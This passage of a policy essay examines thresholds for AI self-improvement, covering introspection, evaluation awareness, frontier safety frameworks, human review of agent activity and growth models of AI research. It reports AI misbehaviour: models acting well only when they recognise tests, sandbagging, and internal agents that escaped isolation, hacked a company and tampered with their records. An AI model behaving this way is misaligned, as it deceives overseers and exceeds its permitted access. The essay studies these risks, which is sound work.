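This counts against the view that self-reports are always imitation, because the model's answer depended on a specific internal state. But at any layer, the reportable part of the model's activations accounts for no more than a tenth of their variance. A model that can name the sport it has selected still can't describe the computation that selected it, let alone predict what would happen if someone changed a weight. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's threshold requires something much closer to that kind of prediction.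 The link between introspection and self-improvement also remains theoretical, because none of these experiments tested whether a model gets better at improving itself when it can introspect.

More modest forms of self-knowledge are already useful. Lindsey reviews earlier work in which larger models gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities for their answers, GPT-3 learned to express its confidence in words, and assistants learned to decline questions they would get wrong. An agent that edits its own code could use calibrated confidence to decide which changes to send to a person. Calibrated confidence doesn't require introspection in the strict sense. For example, in one model, the mechanism that judged whether it knew about a person or thing appeared to be separate from the one that retrieved the facts.

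Self-knowledge might also help people find and correct bad behaviour. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a study in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and the ratings closely matched their behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and mostly reverted when they suppressed the concepts that the training had added. But Lindsey warns that a model with accurate knowledge of its own aims could also misreport them. Developers can rely on self-reports only if they have an independent way to check them.

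### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, hides a model's capabilities. Both require the model only to notice features of its situation, not to understand its own weights, which is much less demanding than the introspection threshold.

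Work reviewed by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang found that leading models in 2024 were well below human level at recognising their own outputs and the setting in which they were running. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an experimental training run. This kind of awareness can therefore grow quickly during training, but the increase alone doesn't show whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

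The effect of such awareness on test results depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. Evaluators will measure a rate of 8 percent, close to the true rate, if it recognises a fifth of the tests, but only 1 percent if it recognises nine tenths of them. The error could be worse for extreme behaviour, because tests for it may look least like ordinary work and so be the easiest to recognise.

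A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and counting its written remarks can miss this. During safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" in the reportable part of a model's activations. When they suppressed those concepts, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. This is more worrying than a count of suspicious remarks, because it indicates that recognising the test had been holding the behaviour back. But the suppression can have other effects, so the rate of bad behaviour afterwards isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in real use.

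Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, would cause a different problem. A failed capability test is reassuring only if the model tried to pass. If it didn't, the developer could leave out safeguards that its own policy requires. A buffer below the threshold allows for small errors in the test, but a model that can choose its score could stay below the buffer too.

### Two ways of putting it into policy

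Google DeepMind's illustrative level for situational awareness has since become a formal part of its policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) defines a Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its setting, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

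The wording is usefully cautious because a model reaches the level if Google can't rule out that it would undermine control, even if Google hasn't shown that it would. Once a model reaches the level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from public release and from high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

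This is nevertheless a "tracked" level, which Google uses for significant but not severe harm. It doesn't restrict further development or require a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google's thresholds for automated AI research belong to a higher tier that does require one. Google may also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. That judgement is hardest for these models, since a model that recognises tests may hide such tendencies during them. Behavioural tests would therefore be poor grounds for accepting the risk unless Google also had evidence from inside the model or from real use.

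OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) puts sandbagging in a weaker group, its research categories, along with long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for these areas. It reserved its High and Critical levels, which require safeguards, for tracked categories, one of which is AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

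OpenAI didn't explain which of these criteria sandbagging failed to meet. Measurability is the most likely one, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities may also hide how good it is at hiding them. That is a reasonable argument against giving sandbagging its own threshold, but sandbagging could still distort test results in the tracked categories. If OpenAI caught a model sandbagging, it would have to reconsider that model's low scores in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

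## Why give self-improvement a threshold of its own?

Biology and cybersecurity are on OpenAI's list because someone could use a capable model to do harm in those fields. The reason for including self-improvement is less obvious, since writing a better training program doesn't itself harm anyone. People who want a threshold for it worry about what could follow, and they make six main arguments. The best are that tests could fall behind as progress speeds up and that harm could happen before a model is released. Some of the others support a different rule from the one companies have written.

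### Other dangers arrive sooner

The most common argument goes like this:

1. AI systems that can do AI research will speed up AI progress in general.
2. General progress brings dangerous abilities along with useful ones.
3. Some defences depend on slow work in the physical world, so they won't speed up to match.
4. Developers should therefore act once a model can speed up research, before the dangerous abilities arrive.

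Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a version of this argument in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. The argument has since become common among researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 18 said automated AI research would amplify other AI risks.

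The third premise matters most, because if defences sped up as much as threats, they would arrive earlier too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, defend the premise with the example of a virus and its vaccine. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to recipients one by one. The researchers are less worried about cyberattacks, since attack and defence are both mostly digital and could speed up together.

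A threshold for self-improvement can warn developers earlier than thresholds for specific dangers, though critics can reply that it duplicates them. A developer that already tests for help with biological weapons will catch a model that can give it, whether people or AI systems did the research behind that model. But a biology test detects the ability only when it is present or close, which may not leave enough time to build some safeguards. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, recommends security that would stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights, which a company can't install in the week a test comes back positive. The note also predicts that some of the most extreme risks, including superhuman persuasion and strategy, will appear only after AI has begun to speed up research. A developer may have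 no test for these.

So the duplication objection holds only for safeguards that a developer can add quickly. A period in which two or three years of progress took one year would be enough to support the argument for a separate threshold. Progress wouldn't have to feed on itself without limit, which is what researchers try to predict with growth models.

### Tests that run on a calendar

Suppose a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities every six months. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the models will improve between tests as much as they used to in 12 months. At five times the old pace, they will improve as much as they used to in 30 months. A buffer below the danger level that used to last six months would then last about five weeks, and a model could spend nearly five months above the danger level before the next test.

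The argument is that safety policies are designed for a certain pace of AI progress and automated research could change that pace, so a developer needs a threshold for the pace itself. Forethought gives several ways a policy could fail when progress is too fast. The developer may need to repeat tests more often and get outside approval more quickly. Staff have less time to discover abilities that nobody thought to test for. If the company stops following its own policy, whistleblowers may not have time to speak up.

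A developer could instead schedule tests by progress, for example after every gain of a certain size. That would fix the timing of the tests, but the people involved wouldn't work any faster. If each round takes outside experts a month and rounds start five weeks apart, the experts have only a few days to discuss the results before the next round. The developer would also have to measure progress, which is most of the work of running an acceleration threshold.

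Forethought would treat any AI that could triple the pace of a company's software progress, compared with 2020–23, as very dangerous. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year. The warning sign is a doubling of the pace, measured as three years' worth of progress in 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. At that point the company would pause unless it had protective measures ready, because progress might soon be much faster than three times the old pace. Forethought also wants a second warning sign, based on which research tasks a model can do alone, in case the speed-up is too sudden for the first to work.

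One of its proposed measures is a speed limit, under which a company would work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster. The proposal makes a large exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and most companies could probably identify such a competitor.

### A certificate for the previous version

A test result describes the version that was tested, so it may no longer apply once a system changes itself. For example, the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes from ordinary work, so a safety certificate issued on the first day would soon have been out of date.

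However, all software changes, and nobody retests a payroll program from scratch after each update. If every change required a new safety certificate, an agent that rewrites its notes every night would need one every day. A sensible rule would sort changes by how much damage they could do and require retesting only after the serious ones. Such a rule would apply to lasting changes in a deployed system, whereas the thresholds companies have written mostly apply to a model's skill at AI research.

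The argument supports a research threshold more directly when the new version is a successor model. An automated research department might produce candidate models faster than people can examine them, and some researchers hope to automate the safety work too. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that this would solve the problem. If people hand over all later safety research to an AI system, their checks of the first version have to be good enough for every version after it. Whether any test or proof could be that good is a mathematical question. Conitzer isn't against getting help from AI, and he thinks an automated process would be better than none if companies go ahead anyway.

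### People who no longer follow the work

Chan and colleagues also argue that people who take less part in AI research will lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. If the systems that replace these people have unintended aims, they could pass those aims on to their successors. Developers should therefore take precautions before they hand over the work, while they still understand it.

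Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how this might happen in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research. The report divides the handover into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. By its account, AI agents already do most of the work and a growing share of the reviewing, while people still set the general direction and approve major steps such as releasing a model. A misaligned agent in this position could tamper with the next model's training data or tests. That model might then be more capable but also misaligned, and help build the one after it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle and point out that it could start without any explosion in capabilities.

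According to the report, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read roughly one record in a million overall. In a separate trial that the report cites, participants' AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen the same option alone.

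The one-in-a-million figure does not by itself show that people have lost control. A bank's fraud staff also look at a tiny share of payments, and the bank still controls its accounts. Review by sampling works if the filter catches the right cases, but here the filter is another AI system, which may have the same faults as the agents it watches. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They suggest planting flawed proposals among the ones that agents submit and measuring how many the human reviewers reject. That would be more informative than counting how many records people read.

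AI might also help people understand the work by explaining it or speeding up safety research. Conitzer is unsure how far explanation can go. He compares it to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has useful opinions about dinner, but no explanation would give it an informed view on emigration. He presents this as one of several possible outcomes, including much milder ones in which AI gets better at what it already does. Today's more mundane risk is that people have ten minutes to review a change to the training code that they would need a day to understand.

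Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's admission that it doesn't know how to reach that point safely. Both companies have reasons to make their technology sound powerful, so these statements are weak evidence that the danger is near. They are better evidence that neither company has an undisclosed solution.

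### Before anyone outside can use it

A company can use a model for its own research months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. If the model could do serious harm in that period, a safety check just before release comes too late. By this argument, a threshold for AI research has to apply from the start of internal use.

Chan and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 that a check before public release would not have prevented. OpenAI had assigned cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

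But those agents were taking hacking tests, not doing AI research. The incident is a good reason to move every safety check earlier, including the ones for cyber risk, but it doesn't by itself justify a separate category. Research agents are different because of what they can access. A public chatbot can't edit its successor's training data or the code that grades its safety tests, but an agent doing the company's research may be able to edit both. Pistillo and colleagues quote a May 2026 report in which METR judged that internal agents plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments".

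Companies also have the most reason to keep research models internal. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to do so, and only a fifth expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on factors such as government intervention or the company's culture. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce, and a company might get more value from a chip by using it for its own research than by serving customers. The main reason for expecting release was money. A startup founder said that holding a model back is expensive for companies that have to keep raising billions from investors. If the founder is right, the gap between internal use and release will stay short, and a check at release will miss less.

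### A lead that compounds

Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a very large one. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. On this argument, there needs to be a threshold where a lead could begin to compound, because others may be unable to respond after that.

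Forethought adds that software progress unsettles rivals more than hardware progress does. Companies can roughly observe how much computing hardware a competitor has, which helps them rule out that it has shot ahead, but they can't observe its algorithms. A company that suspects a rival of a secret breakthrough may cut corners to catch up, even if the breakthrough never happened.

However, ideas leak, employees change jobs and competitors make the same discoveries. Chan and colleagues accept that such diffusion could preserve the checks, and cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That is a short lead at today's pace. But if the leaders moved five times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, it would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. Diffusion would also have to speed up to maintain the current balance.

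A company's own threshold is also poorly suited to limiting that company's power, because the usual responses to a dangerous model are to secure the weights and restrict access, which leaves fewer people in control of a powerful system. Forethought proposes that a responsible outside organisation approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Without some outside check like this, a threshold could reduce the risk of theft but concentrate power further.

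### Where would the line go?

Two objections apply to all six arguments. According to *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), crossing the threshold is not dangerous in itself, and critics regard the milestone as little more than automated coding. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed by Field and colleagues, objected that the change seems "much more gradual" than the sudden start people talk about. AI already helps to build AI, and there may be no natural point at which that help becomes self-improvement.

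Speed limits are justified despite both objections. Driving fast harms nobody by itself, and the difference between 50 and 51 miles an hour is trivial, but legislators still pick a number because higher speeds make crashes more likely and more serious. A self-improvement threshold is harder to apply. Police can measure a car's speed in a second, using agreed units, but there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research or AI's share of it.

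Even specialists struggle to agree on what they would be measuring. Conitzer describes a working group at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which the world should go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Members soon found they first had to settle how much of the work people could still be doing. Their conditions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the deeper problem was that members had different outcomes in mind. That group would find it hard to write a threshold, but a company that only wants to know whether its tests still keep up has an easier job.

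### What researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed about this and spoke to the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

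But participants split on whether to have red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher explained that a more concrete line is easier to check but further removed from the danger it stands for. A coding test gives a precise score, for example, but a model could pass the test without being able to speed up research. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it.

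Others doubted that anyone could enforce a line. One researcher at an AI company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was also a concern, because a line drawn too early could hold back useful work and one drawn too late wouldn't help when people needed it. Another company researcher thought that AI might cross any line chosen now without much happening, which would make the line look silly in hindsight. A former company researcher viewed red lines more favorably, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is hard to argue with.

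Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research a company has automated. A threshold that triggers a report does little harm if it is set too low, but one that triggers a halt needs to be set accurately. Much of the opposition was to fixed limits with drastic consequences, so it applies less to a threshold whose first consequence is disclosure.

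The sample was small and not random. Ten of the 25 participants joined through personal contacts or recommendations, and people who think about the subject may have been more willing to talk. A single researcher developed the themes, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are also more than a year old, and participants described systems that could then handle programming tasks of an hour or two. The participants' reasons are more useful than the count of who held each view. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Some company researchers thought this was because academics hadn't seen the progress at first hand, and sceptics pointed out that companies benefit from exaggerating it.

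The worry about losing useful work applies especially to safety research. An agent that can design experiments, write training code and interpret the results can help make models safer as well as more capable. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. A halt triggered by research skill would stop both kinds of work. Forethought suggests that companies past the threshold should spend at least twice as much of their AI systems' working time on alignment as on improving capabilities. Alignment here means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Forethought acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and that the two kinds of work may be hard to separate. Still, a rule about how a company uses its research agents would preserve more useful work than a ban on having them.

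### Two parties deciding whether to start

If one company stops at a threshold, a rival may still cross it. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this description with a simple game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Whoever starts gains a benefit of 1, and starting causes expected damage *r* to both parties. In one version the damage adds up, so two starts cause 2*r*. In the other the risk is shared, because the process is either disastrous or harmless no matter who starts it, so a second start adds no damage.

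| Version of the game | Both start | Only A starts (A's result, B's result) | Neither starts | What each party should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each | Start, and both gain |
| Damage adds up, *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each | Start, and both lose |
| Damage adds up, *r* = 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Hold back |
| Risk is shared, *r* = 3/2 | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Whatever the other party does |

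When damage adds up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does, so each should start if *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss if *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Both parties gain if they both start when *r* is below 1/2, and even a party that cares only about itself has no reason to start when *r* is above 1.

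The shared-risk version never produces a prisoner's dilemma. If the other party has already started, the risk is already present, so joining in adds a benefit of 1. If it hasn't, starting yields 1 − *r*, which is a loss when *r* is above 1. When the risk is that high, it is stable for both to hold back and also for both to go ahead. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well light some too, since that won't change whether the house burns. But neither would light the first candle. He suspects that people could reach the bad outcome through habit, if they had safely lit small candles for years before the shops began to sell only very large ones.

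In a prisoner's dilemma, both parties want to break an agreement to stop, so a threshold works only if someone detects and punishes cheating. In the flammable house, each prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will, so a public commitment with credible reporting might be enough. Real companies have no single button to press, but Conitzer points out that people could create a sharp decision by clearly defining a red line. This supports setting a threshold even if it is partly arbitrary, because two parties can't coordinate on stopping at a point that neither has defined.

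The game assumes that both parties face the same damage and agree on how large it is. Suppose instead that one believes *r* is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The confident party starts in either version. If damage adds up, the cautious party still holds back and, by its own estimate, loses 3/2. If the risk is shared, the cautious party joins in and cuts that loss to 1/2, though it still believes the enterprise is a mistake. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions, and he doesn't claim to know *r*. Most people at the October event would have put it far above 3/2. The companies that are going ahead presumably think it is lower, or expect someone else to go ahead anyway.

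## When would AI progress begin to feed itself?

A natural threshold for AI progress may be the point where each improvement brings the next one sooner, even if the developer adds no staff or chips. I. J. Good expected this to happen once machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Researchers have since tried to estimate those returns. The most careful estimate puts today's AI research below the point where progress feeds itself, but modest changes to its uncertain inputs would reverse that result.

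### Returns to research

If AI systems did all of a company's research and its stock of chips never grew, only the software could improve. Doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries would run out, so each further improvement would take more work.

The balance between the two depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times the software's quality doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. One more doubling of quality therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The company has twice the workforce after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

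With *r* = 1.2, total effort has to grow 1.78-fold for each doubling, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last (1.78 ÷ 2). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.7, the third takes 9.5 and the seventh takes six. With *r* = 0.7, effort has to grow 2.69-fold, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes 12 months, the second takes 16 months, the third takes 22 and the eighth takes eight years. At exactly *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

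So full automation alone doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up, since progress at a fully automated company with *r* = 0.7 would slow down. *r* also can't stay above 1 forever, because the formula would then predict infinitely good software. In the first case, it predicts this after about nine years, which is the sum of all the intervals.

Estimates of *r* for AI are mostly above 1. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared.

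That timing depends on the starting pace as well as on *r*. If software begins by tripling in efficiency each year, the simple model reaches ten times that pace in about five years with *r* = 1.2 and about two years with *r* = 1.9. Getting there in 18 months requires a faster start, which full automation might provide. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. But Chan and colleagues also describe the data behind *r* as limited and the uncertainty as substantial.

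### The loop as it is now

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so *r* alone doesn't measure how strong the feedback is today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that also covers partial automation. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. This happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1: *r*, how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and how strongly AI capability responds to better software.

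They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past models that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. They set *r* at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if seven more points of capability triple the research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

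To compare this with reality, Cunningham and colleagues take two Claude models 16 points apart. When Anthropic released the weaker one in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

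At 9 percent per point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under half. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, as in the *r* = 0.7 case. Progress has stayed fast because companies keep adding both. Each year, the leading developers' staff has grown to two to three times its previous size, and the world's stock of AI chips to about 3.3 times.

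The 9 percent could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and speeding up an engineer speeds up only part of the research. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 2 percent each. To quadruple productivity overall, the last eight must have added about 17 percent each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

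The threshold also depends on how fast the software behind the leading models improves, and estimates range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the slower figure puts the threshold at about 18 percent per point and the faster one at about 7 percent, so at tenfold a year the present loop would already be strong enough to meet it. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of the paper's nine authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calculation helps identify what companies would need to publish, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, but it doesn't show that the loop is safely below the threshold.

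### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research, based on how much further improvement each improvement brings about:

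*R* = *χa* ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that potential that gets through testing, review and training into the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 2, then *R* is 0.75. Burtsev calls a system with *R* above 1 supercritical and one with *R* below 1 subcritical.

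Feedback can matter a great deal in a subcritical system. If each gain leads to another three quarters as large, the whole series adds up to four times the first gain. The process still depends on outside effort to start each new series.

Burtsev simulates four scenarios that differ only in *a* and compares them with one that has no feedback. Capability runs from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current research paradigm). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at 0.8. An improvement takes six months to feed back into research. The peak values of *R* below follow from his formula.

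| Scenario | *a* | Peak *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid AGI-to-ASI | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the smooth-scaling scenario, *R* never gets close to 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the weakly supercritical scenario, *R* is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30. *R* falls back below 1 well before AGI arrives, but the system keeps the lead it gained.

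The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the no-feedback path so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and he has no direct estimates of *a* or of how quickly research gets harder. Placing superintelligence so close to the limit also makes the no-feedback path very slow, so feedback can save many years.

The behaviour near *R* = 1 is more informative than the dates. Once *R* passes 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but the growth is slow at first and would look like ordinary acceleration rather than a sudden jump. In this model, a system whose *R* peaked at 0.99 would reach AGI at almost the same time as one whose *R* peaked at 1.06.

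Rapid progress doesn't prove that AI has crossed the threshold either. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing *R*. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed. With *R* at 2, a gain can double at most once per cycle, however much research the company does.

Improvements can also spread between companies. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each company is subcritical alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, three subcritical developers that share improvements freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three rival blocs that share less take about 4.4 years, even though they put in 50% more effort.

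### What could slow the loop

Experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones, and AI might help them extrapolate more accurately.

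Better algorithms may also be of little use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic advances helped mainly in large training runs. If that remains true, an automated research team could invent excellent methods and get little from them until its company built more data centres. They also suggest that perhaps researchers found methods that suit large runs because companies were making their runs larger, and would look for different ones if computing power stopped growing.

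Tasks that only people can do would limit the speed-up too. If they take up a tenth of a research project's time, the project can't go more than ten times faster, even if AI systems finish everything else instantly. Choosing which questions to pursue, a skill researchers call taste, may be one of these tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Training runs would also limit the speed-up, because they can take three months or more and adding researchers doesn't shorten them.

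AI may also help with only part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which two necessary processes each use computing power. If they use equal amounts and AI reduces one to nothing, the total falls only by half. Progress then comes in a spurt that ends when the unimproved process accounts for most of the computing. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster. A company's progress could therefore accelerate steeply in coding and mathematics but much less in work that is harder to verify.

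Finally, the remaining problems may be harder for AI than for people. The estimates of *r* already allow for discoveries getting harder to find, but they come from past research, done mostly by people. Some observers say AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. In response, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. An agent that can solve only the easier problems could make rapid gains at first and then stall where a person would have continued.

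METR has tested AI agents on a problem that people had already worked on extensively, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had sped up the training 33-fold in 82 steps, and that each 1 percent improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 of computing. The agents made only small contributions. That is evidence for the apple-picking view, though the contest is only about speed on one small model, and a company can give its agents many problems that people have explored less.

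Chan and colleagues weigh most of these brakes and conclude that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence, though they don't claim that one has begun. They think productivity gains from AI are still below the necessary level but probably getting close to it, and some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is a reason to prepare even if an explosion is less likely than not. It is much weaker grounds for predicting one, because the evidence on several of the brakes is mixed, indirect or missing.

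### Where each view would put the line

Chan and colleagues argue that a threshold set at full automation would come too late. If progress can speed up tenfold in 18 months, a government that starts writing rules at that point will finish them after the systems they cover have been replaced. They want reporting to begin now on measures such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of progress. They also want governments to consider tools for later use, including limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres.

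Under the condition in Cunningham and colleagues, the threshold would be a return of about 15 percent more research productivity for each point of capability. A model could reach that threshold long before it could do a researcher's whole job, or might not reach it even then if experiments were the bottleneck. The number is too uncertain to write into a policy today, but a company could track its own return from one model to the next and act if it kept rising.

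Burtsev's model creates a problem for any threshold based on what an AI model can do. Two companies could use the same AI model and end up on opposite sides of *R* = 1, because one puts more of the AI model's ideas into its next system. Two companies could also each stay below 1 but exceed it together, and neither would detect this by applying a threshold only to itself.

A company could not decide when to act from *R* alone, even if it measured *R* perfectly. A company with *R* below 1 that quadruples the value of every discovery could progress too fast for its safety tests to keep up, while one with *R* barely above 1 might take years to reach that point. A threshold based on pace, like Forethought's proposed warning at twice the old speed, would identify the first company. *R* would help show whether the speed-up was likely to continue if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

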